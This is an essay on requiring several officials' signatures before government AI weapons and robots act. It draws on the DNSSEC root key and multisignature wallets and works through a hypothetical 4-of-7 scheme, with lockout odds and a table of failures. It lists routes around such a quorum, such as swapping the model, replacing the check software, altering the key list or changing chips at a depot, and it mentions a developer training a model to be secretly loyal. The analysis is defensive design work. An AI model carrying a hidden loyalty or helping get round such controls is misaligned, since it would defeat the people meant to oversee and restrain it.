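No government is publicly known to require several officials' keys before an AI system carries out a command. The closest U.S. rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version required three senior officials to approve certain new weapons before development and three to approve them again before fielding, although the deputy defense secretary could waive the review in urgent cases. The officials approved a type of weapon on paper. No machine checked for their approval, and the review did not cover orders later given to the weapon.

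In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also calls for steerable, controllable systems with clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. That chain ends with one person, so it spreads power only as long as people who might refuse orders hold the positions below.

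Other commitments require human involvement but not the approval of several people. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) reports that in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. One leader's judgment would satisfy that wording. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. A statute would at least be harder to remove than the directive, which the Pentagon can rescind at any time.

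A signature rule for autonomous weapons would also need to define what it covers. Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means.

### What the officials would sign

Officials could approve a whole system, a class of commands, a single command or a change to the system. The frequencies in the table are rough guesses.

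| What the signatures approve | How often | What one commander could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model for a particular job | A few times a year | Give it any order the job allows |
| A class of commands, such as strikes in one area for one week | Daily or weekly | Choose the targets in that area |
| A single command | Up to many times a minute | Only what the signers approved |
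| A change to the model, its instructions or the list of keys | With each update | Use the existing system as before |

To approve a model, the officials would sign a hash of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Forethought already recommends that developers hash the weights right after training and store the hash in several safe places, so that people can detect tampering. A machine could recompute the hash before loading the model and load it only if the hashes matched and enough officials had signed. The signatures would also have to cover the model's standing instructions, because a model with the same weights can behave very differently if those instructions change.

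A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the model since the officials signed, but the officials can't use it to detect what the developer put there earlier. If the developer had trained the model to be secretly loyal to someone, they would approve the model with that loyalty in it.

The closest proposal for authorizing classes of commands is the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. Commanders would decide in advance how much autonomy each certified system may have, for a limited time, in each part of the battlefield, based on the risk there. A quorum could make this decision instead.

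Signers can miss a harmful operation if they approve its commands one at a time, even though this seems to give them the most control. Oktenli points out that such an operation can consist of steps that each look permissible, such as moving somewhere, scanning something and opening something. Officials who saw a request to fly drones to the capital, and a separate one to test radio jamming there, might approve both without recognizing a coup. They would have a better chance of recognizing it if they had to approve the mission as a whole.

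### Where a machine would check the signatures

The AI model could check the signatures itself, but anyone who could deceive the model might then bypass the quorum. A separate program on a central server would be harder to deceive, but its administrators could disable the quorum requirement for every weapon at once.

A chip in each weapon could instead hold the officials' public keys and block the trigger until it received enough signatures. Removing the rule by hand would require access to hundreds or thousands of weapons, and the mechanics who did the work would have a chance to refuse. If the manufacturer could update the chips remotely, one person with the update key could remove the rule alone.

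Wherever the check runs, someone could get around the quorum in at least four ways: by loading a different model, replacing the program that checks signatures, putting new names on the list of keys, or connecting the weapon to another computer that doesn't require signatures. If a single administrator can do any of these things, a 5-of-7 rule has an effective threshold of one. The government could require the same quorum for every such change, but a machine would have to enforce that requirement too. Because the government owns the machine, it could build a version without the check, given enough time and willing engineers.

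A company that supplied the AI could hold one of the required keys or run the check on its own computers. In 2025 Forethought saw promise in contracts because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. However, a government can replace a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. They add that the memorandum places accountability for military AI within the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

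The memorandum's contract rules make an outside check even harder. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), contracts must prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. A company that stopped a weapon by withholding its signature would seem to be doing that.

Davidson suggests using two companies' models in each military robot, one to control it and the other to shut it down if necessary. If one company had built a secret loyalty into its model, the other's model could stop the robot. This protects the government from its suppliers, but a government that controlled both models could still replace whichever one blocked its orders.

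### How government AI differs from the root key and shared wallets

Computers outside ICANN's control enforce the rules of DNSSEC. If ICANN published an unsigned list of keys, resolvers that check signatures would reject it, so a forger needs a valid signature. Computers outside the wallet owners' control likewise enforce a blockchain's rules, as the owners of the frozen Parity wallets found. But a government may itself run the software that checks its officials' signatures, and a technician who disabled that software would need no signatures. Requiring several signatures would still stop a general or a foreign spy who had one key and no access to the software, but it would protect much less against a head of government who could order the technician to disable it.

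The root key also signs only about four times a year, while AI systems may need instructions constantly. Oktenli describes autonomous agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute. At 200 a minute, with ten seconds to read each one, one signer's work would take about 33 people, and five signatures on each decision would take about 167. Signers under that pressure would probably approve requests without reading them. Approving new models and updates is much more like the root ceremony, because a government can schedule it and give the signers hours or days to check.

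ICANN broadcasts its ceremonies and publishes the logs, and anyone can look up a payment on Ethereum. But military commands are usually secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a quorum had approved one or someone had bypassed the quorum. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack access to this kind of work and that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data. It proposes logging all government use of AI, keeping the logs as federal records, and automatically reporting suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that oversees US surveillance.

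Such reports would give a few people with security clearances some of the information that the public has about the root key. They depend on a complete log. If an official ran a copy of the model on an unmonitored computer, the committee would have no record of it.

The last difference is that ICANN can stockpile signatures, which gave it weeks to spare when the safe jammed in 2020. An order to attack depends on where people are at the time, so a government that lost its quorum during a crisis would have no reserve of valid orders. If it did stockpile orders, they could be as dangerous as the approvals the thieves collected at Drift.

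*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers whether people could nevertheless authorize autonomous weapons in advance, through a kind of contract covering actions in a future situation. Such a contract would have to state the conditions under which it applies. In August 2026 Oktenli argued, again for the Modern War Institute, that an authorization should lapse if the sensor data, the model version, the target track or the policy changes before the machine acts.

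Conditions make a stored order safer, but they add another way to trigger it. The machine uses its own sensors to check whether the conditions hold, and an enemy can interfere with those sensors. Oktenli worries about short bursts of jamming, timed so that one clean reading restores a weapon's permission to fire. Oktenli's remedy is to withdraw permission as soon as the evidence deteriorates and to restore it only after good evidence has lasted for a while or a person has confirmed it.

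### Objections and replies

Critics of human approval in general say it comes too late. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls the usual requirement, that a human must approve every use of lethal force, "as obvious as it is wrong", because the situation has changed by the time a machine requests approval for a specific strike. The Lieber Institute adds that approval requires a communications link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, and that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three.

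Requiring several officials to approve a command makes the delay worse. If each of seven officials can respond in time 80% of the time, independently of the others, a 5-of-7 rule blocks about 15% of urgent commands. A lower threshold would block fewer commands but let a smaller group misuse the system.

The replies on record either have people decide earlier or reserve human decisions for the gravest actions. The Lieber Institute would have commanders approve systems and areas before the fighting starts. Oktenli rejects slowing machines to human speed and would ask for a person's approval only where an action risks irreversible harm. Oktenli's August article similarly argues that lawyers don't have to work at a weapon's speed because they can review the rules for engagement before anyone uses it.

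The commands most useful for a coup can usually wait for a quorum. An order to shoot down an incoming missile must be given within seconds, but an order to send armed machines into the country's own capital, or to change whom they obey, could normally wait an hour for five officials to approve it. Someone would still have to write down which commands can wait, and a leader planning a coup would have a strong reason to call the situation an emergency.

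Requiring approval before machines can act also gives power to those who can withhold it. Under a 5-of-7 rule, three conspirators among the signers could keep the government's machines idle while other forces seized the capital. An enemy could try to do the same by jamming the link between the signers and the weapons. Oktenli acknowledges this problem and proposes that a weapon that loses permission to attack should keep permission to navigate, observe and return to a safe area. That preserves the weapon but does not help a government that needs to use it against a coup.

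One objection is that a country with slower rules may lose to a foreign competitor without them. Forethought accepts that some of its rules may slow the adoption of AI, and writes that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". It therefore prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Oktenli replies more confidently that control makes fast adoption possible, since commanders will not trust a weapon in battle if they cannot limit what it does. That is a good reason to give a commander control, but not to make the commander share it with six other officials.

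None of these writers has measured how much a quorum would slow a military. The harm from the delay would depend heavily on what the officials had to sign. Waiting a few hours to approve a new model would matter little in most wars, but the same wait before every strike would make the weapons useless.

Another problem is that all the signers may answer to one superior. The three officials who reviewed weapons under the 2023 directive worked in the same department, and a deputy secretary there could waive their review. Officials who owe their jobs to the president may sign whatever the president wants, and the president can dismiss those who refuse. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It argues that some leaders seize power only if an easy opportunity arises, and that other powerful people have their own reasons to defend a rule that stops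 anyone from taking over. Its proposals also include a possible court veto, which would involve someone outside the chain of command.

People who share a superior sometimes refuse orders, as the South Korean commanders did. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. If one official in three is willing to comply, a president has to ask three people on average to get one signature and 15 to get five. Asking 15 people takes longer, which gives the public and the legislature more time to react. Requiring five signatures does not hinder a president who has already appointed five loyal signers.

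The signers can also influence one another. Davidson describes a common tactic in military coups, in which the leader gathers the senior officers, announces that they have all agreed, and waits for objections. Each officer stays silent for fear of being the only one to object. A screen showing that four of the five required signatures were in could put the same pressure on the fifth signer.

Even a quorum that no leader controls is a small group with a great deal of power. Forethought warns that a committee charged with interpreting the rules for AI systems could stage a coup itself if the systems deferred to it completely. If a court claimed to run the country today, the army would probably ignore it, but AI systems that obeyed any five valid signatures would also obey five officials who made the same claim.

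## One authorization scheme tested against the recorded failures

The proposals for government AI leave out most of the details that led to the failures at the DNS root and in multisignature wallets. Suppose a country fills them in by law. Four of seven named officials must sign an order before the government may use more than 100 AI-controlled drones and ground robots in a domestic security operation. The country, the law and its numbers are hypothetical.

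### The scheme

The seven officials are the interior and defense ministers, the leaders of the governing and opposition parties in the legislature, two retired judges whom the supreme court selects, and the national ombudsman.

The election commission issues the keys. It meets each official in person and hands over a sealed signing device, which generates a private key that never leaves it. The commission records the matching public key after the official shows that the device can sign. If a seal breaks on the way, the commission discards the device. Similarly, IANA must treat a new root key as compromised if couriers lose track of any card or device that carries a copy.

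Under this scheme, nobody keeps a copy of an official's key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), NIST's draft guidance for US agencies, advises against backing up most signature keys because a copy would cast doubt on who had signed. The guidance does not bind national security systems, but the reasoning applies to them too.

Each official keeps the device in a safe at work. The two ministers and the leader of the governing party work in the same government complex.

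The device's screen says in a plain sentence how many machines the order covers, where they may operate, when the order starts and ends, and how much force they may use. Below that it shows the order's number and hash. It does not show how many officials have already signed, so nobody has to refuse knowing that three others have signed.

A chip in each machine checks the signatures and unlocks the motors only if four different keys on the current list have signed, 24 hours have passed since the fourth signature, and no more than 72 hours since the first. The chip also checks a register that the commission runs and all seven officials can read. Any three officials can cancel an order by signing a notice there. If the chip gets no response from the register, the machine stays where it is.

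A chip cannot detect how many other machines are taking part, so the interior ministry could split a large operation into several small ones. The law therefore lets the ministry use only 100 marked machines on its own authority. Every other machine always needs four signatures for domestic use. Security Alliance's *Secure Multisig Best Practices* allows a similar exception for frequent wallet operations with tight limits enforced by code.

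Changing the list of officials or the chips' software also takes four signatures, followed by a seven-day wait. If fewer than four keys survive, two thirds of the legislature can approve a new list, which technicians install in each machine by hand.

The law deliberately makes this last route slow. Under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff generate a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere if neither of ICANN's facilities is accessible. The equivalent here would be a new list of officials hastily drawn up outside the normal rules, which is what a coup leader would want. Barker and Barker likewise advise planners to keep a failed authorization system's restrictions in place while restoring it.

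### How often the scheme would lock out

Four absences among the seven officials cause a lockout, because authorization takes four and only three would remain. An official who doesn't answer within 24 hours counts as absent. *Multisig SOP*, a set of operating rules for people who sign for Safe wallets, sets the same limit for emergencies and allows 48 hours for other requests. The chances below assume that each official is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others.

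| Officials unreachable | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³ | 0.2552% |
| Five | 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9² | 0.0170% |
| Six or seven | 7 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9 + 0.1⁷ | 0.0006% |
| Any of these | Sum | 0.27% |

The scheme would lock out about one order in 370. But three of the devices are in the same government complex, which a fire, a siege or a power cut might put out of reach, say, 5% of the time.

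- While the complex is open (95% of the time), the chance of lockout is still 0.27%, which contributes 0.95 × 0.27% = 0.26%.
- While it is closed (5% of the time), all four remaining officials must sign. The chance that at least one is unreachable is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%, which contributes 0.05 × 34.4% = 1.72%.

The total is about 2%, or one order in 50, and the shared building accounts for most of it. Moving one of the three devices elsewhere would reduce the total to 0.67%. Making all seven officials twice as reachable would reduce it only to 0.95%. A country with this problem should therefore move a device before it tries to make its officials easier to reach.

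Every order also depends on the commission's register. If the register fails 1% of the time, the total failure rate rises from 2% to 3%, and adding officials cannot bring it below 1%.

### The failures, one by one

| Failure | What would happen | Remedy | Cost | Has the remedy worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jammed safe, as at the DNS root | One official cannot sign, but the other six can | Separate safes and a locksmith on call | Seven places to guard | Yes. ICANN drilled its safe open, with weeks to spare |
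| Stranded holders, as in the pandemic | Four absences block every order | Deputies who can sign for absent officials | More people to bribe or deceive | Yes. ICANN's staff used the officers' cards in 2020 |
| A lost key or share, as at the IACR | The chance of lockout rises from 0.27% to 1.6% | The other officials approve a replacement key | A seven-day wait and an update to every machine | Yes. Ronin replaced four validators two days after finding its theft |
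| An unrevoked delegation, as at Ronin | A deputy can still sign after the official returns | Delegations that expire after 14 days | One may expire during a crisis | Partly. ICANN's delegation ended on time, but people had to return the keys |
| A shared administrator, as at Multichain | A technician who manages four devices can sign alone | Each institution manages its own device | Seven support teams of uneven quality | Unproven. ICANN and Verisign separate their staff, but nobody has measured the effect |
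| A shared software flaw, as at THORChain | A thief copies four or more keys | Three makes of device, none with more than three keys | Three products to test and update | Partly. A different signature method happened to protect some of THORChain's coins |
| A false display, as at Bybit | Officials read about 150 machines for a flood and sign for 3,000 in the capital | Comparing hashes on a second computer | Several minutes for each signer | Unproven. ICANN compares hashes at root ceremonies, but no public case shows this stopping an attack |
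| An old approval reused, as at Drift | Someone starts an operation with signatures from months ago | Expiry dates and single-use numbers | Officials sign again if plans slip | Partly. Root signatures expire as designed, but Fernandez tested single-use numbers only in simulation |

The jammed safe does the least damage because each device has its own safe. The damage would be greater if the government put the three devices in the complex into one safe to save money.

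A stolen key is more harmful than a lost one because a thief could use it throughout the seven days it takes to change the list. The scheme therefore lets the commission suspend a key as soon as its owner reports it missing. Suspending a key quickly is reasonably safe because suspension can only block orders, although a dishonest commission could lock everyone out by suspending four keys.

A 4-of-7 rule works well with three makes of device, one holding three keys and the others two each. A flaw in any one make then exposes at most three keys, one too few to sign, and a fault that disables any one make leaves at least four, just enough to sign. A manufacturer might also end support for a device, as happened to ICANN. The chips in the machines are a separate risk. If they all run the same program, a single bug could make every machine accept an order without signatures, however varied the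 officials' devices are.

Security Alliance's *Secure Multisig Signing Process* also tells signers to compare hashes before they approve a request, to guard against a false display. Trail of Bits' *The Custodial Stablecoin Rekt Test* (2025) warns that having several signers is useless if they all rely on the same method of verification. If the interior ministry supplied the second computers for all seven officials, its technicians could alter every machine. Each of the four institutions should therefore buy its own computers and get the text of the order by a separate route. Some risk would remain even then, since current hardware cannot, according to Trail of Bits, completely guarantee that signers see what they sign.

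Reusing an old approval is harder if the chip checks its age as well as its number. Fernandez's program checks both. In one test, it rejected all 200 genuine approvals that it received six minutes after their creation, one minute past its limit. Safe wallets number their requests in sequence, and *Multisig SOP* warns that a signature on a number far ahead stays valid until the wallet reaches that number, so the chip should accept only the next number.

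The scheme also has to decide whether to count a signature from an official who has since left. Fernandez's program still accepts an approval if the signer revoked the key after signing, which is sensible for a record of past decisions. Doing the same for an order that has not started yet is riskier, because the official may have left after someone found that the key was stolen. The chip therefore checks each signature against the list of signers in force when the machine starts, so replacing one signer during the 24-hour wait can cancel an order that needed that signature.

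### Where the remedies conflict

Barker and Barker write that "key confidentiality requirements conflict with continuity of operations requirements" when an organization copies its keys. Adding an official creates the same conflict. The table assumes that each official is unreachable 10% of the time, as before, and that a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key.

| Rule | Chance of lockout | Chance of theft |
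|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.019% |
| 4-of-8 | 0.043% | 0.037% |
| 5-of-8 | 0.50% | 0.0015% |

Adding an eighth official cuts lockouts to about a sixth but doubles the chance of theft. Raising the threshold as well makes theft less likely than it was with seven officials, but lockouts more common. The right choice depends on whether it is worse for the machines to be unable to move or for the wrong people to control them. Theft seems much worse in a domestic security operation, because the government can still send human police during a lockout.

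Officials could prevent lockouts by signing some orders in advance. If three of them left signatures with the commission for use in a disaster, an order would need only one more. The chance that all four other officials were unreachable is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. But anyone who controlled the commission's store of signatures would also need only one more. Advance signatures would be safer if they covered only unarmed machines doing flood rescue in a named region for the next 30 days.

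Appointing a deputy for an absent official can restore a quorum but give one person control of more keys. Suppose the president can dismiss both ministers and directs the leader of the governing party, and so controls three keys. If a judge falls ill and appoints a deputy who works for the interior ministry, the president controls all four. The register would still show four names, and the chip would accept them. The scheme should require each deputy to come from the same institution as the absent official, and should bar anyone from serving as a deputy who is already on the list or acting for another official. These rules leave a small institution with few candidates.

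The 24-hour wait gives deceived officials time to discover a fraud, but a real emergency may be over by then. As a compromise, six signatures could waive the wait. If each official is unreachable 10% of the time, the waiver would be unavailable 15% of the time, and the interior ministry would then have to manage with its 100 machines for a day. A false display shown to six officials would also get around the wait, so the hash comparison would matter most when the wait is waived, which is also when officials have the least time for it.

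The right to cancel also needs a threshold. If cancelling takes three officials and four of the seven have been deceived, the other three must all be reachable to stop the order. At 90% availability each, the chance of that is 73% (0.9³). Letting any two cancel would raise it to 97%, but would also let two officials block every operation, whereas blocking one by refusing to sign takes four.

Two pieces of advice for wallet owners are hard to follow in government. *Multisig SOP* tells signers never to reveal their role, because criminals might threaten them. But citizens need to know who the seven officials are to hold them responsible. *Multisig SOP* also tells each later signer to confirm that the holder of the first key signed willingly. A phone call could expose coercion, but it would also reveal that somebody important had already agreed, which the device's screen is meant to hide from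 later signers.

### Drills

*Multisig SOP* requires people who sign less than once a quarter to take part in quarterly rehearsals. For a rehearsal, the election commission could send the seven officials an order for one test machine and record how long each official took to respond. The order would include that machine's serial number so that no other machine would accept it. After a few years, the country would have its own figure to replace the guess of 10%.

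One drill a year should take place with the government complex closed. All four officials outside it would have to sign, so the drill would show the commission whether they can. Another drill should use a deputy, and a third should take the register offline to check that the machines stay put.

The commission could also slip a false order into each drill that shows one text on the official's computer and another on the signing device. An official would pass by refusing to sign and warning the others. Four drills a year would produce 28 results. A perfect score would be encouraging but weak evidence, since officials who each missed one false order in ten would still have a 5% chance of catching all 28 (0.9²⁸). Officials may be more careful if they suspect a drill, so the commission should not announce which orders are real until the officials have decided whether to sign.

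Drills would also expose missing instructions before a crisis. According to its change log, PTI's disaster procedure had no scenario for signing months ahead until 7 April 2020, 16 days before ICANN had to do so.

### An inventory of controllers

Barker and Barker require an organization to list all its long-term keys and advise recording each key's owner, purpose and expiry date. The list should include the owner's contact details but not the private key. IANA suggests that each person who holds a recovery share should name an emergency contact, which would help if an official disappeared.

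Such a list would show seven owners. To find out who controls the keys, the commission would also have to ask who can log in to each device, who updates it, who can open the safe and who can dismiss the official. It would then list every route to a deployment, as Wu and colleagues recommend. The table again covers the case where a president controls three keys.

| Route | Smallest group that could use it | Controllers |
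|---|---|---|
| An ordinary order | The president and one other official | 2 |
| A new list of officials or new chip software | The same two, after seven days | 2 |
| A new list after a mass loss of keys | Two thirds of the legislature and the technicians | Depends on party discipline |
| Replacing the chips by hand | The head of the depot, if the mechanics obey | 1 |

The nominal threshold is four, but against this president the effective threshold for an ordinary order is two. Giving the defense minister's key to a third judge would raise the effective threshold to three, but it would also give the elected government less say over security, which many voters would reasonably dislike.

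The scheme's effective threshold is one because of the depot. The law can make an attack through the depot slow and visible. If ten mechanics each replaced one chip an hour, they would need about 38 eight-hour days to convert 3,000 machines. Surprise inspections every two weeks, by people who do not work for the depot's head, would probably catch them long before they finished.

The commission should repeat the inventory every quarter and whenever someone with access changes jobs. At the DNS root, IANA's procedure requires a new safe combination whenever one of the two people who know it leaves. The equivalent here would be changing the passwords and the safe's combination on the day a technician leaves. Barker and Barker also call for regular reviews of the logs to check that people used only the keys they were allowed to.

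### Automatic expiry

An official who plans to be away would sign a statement that names the deputy, the first and last day, and the kinds of order the deputy may approve. The chip would reject the deputy's signature after the last day, so nobody would have to remember to remove the permission. The law would limit each permission to 14 days. An official who needed longer would have to sign again, and the commission would send a reminder two days before the permission expired.

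The chip needs the current date to check whether a delegation has expired. If it relied on its own clock, a mechanic could turn the clock back and revive an expired delegation. It should instead take the time from the register's signed answer, but this gives more power to whoever runs the register.

The officials' keys should expire too. The 2020 edition of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* suggests a limit of two years for private authorization keys. If the commission issued all seven keys on the same day, they would all expire together, and a delay in replacing them would leave no official able to authorize anything. Issuing one every three or four months avoids this and gives the commission regular practice at replacing keys before it has to do so in an emergency.
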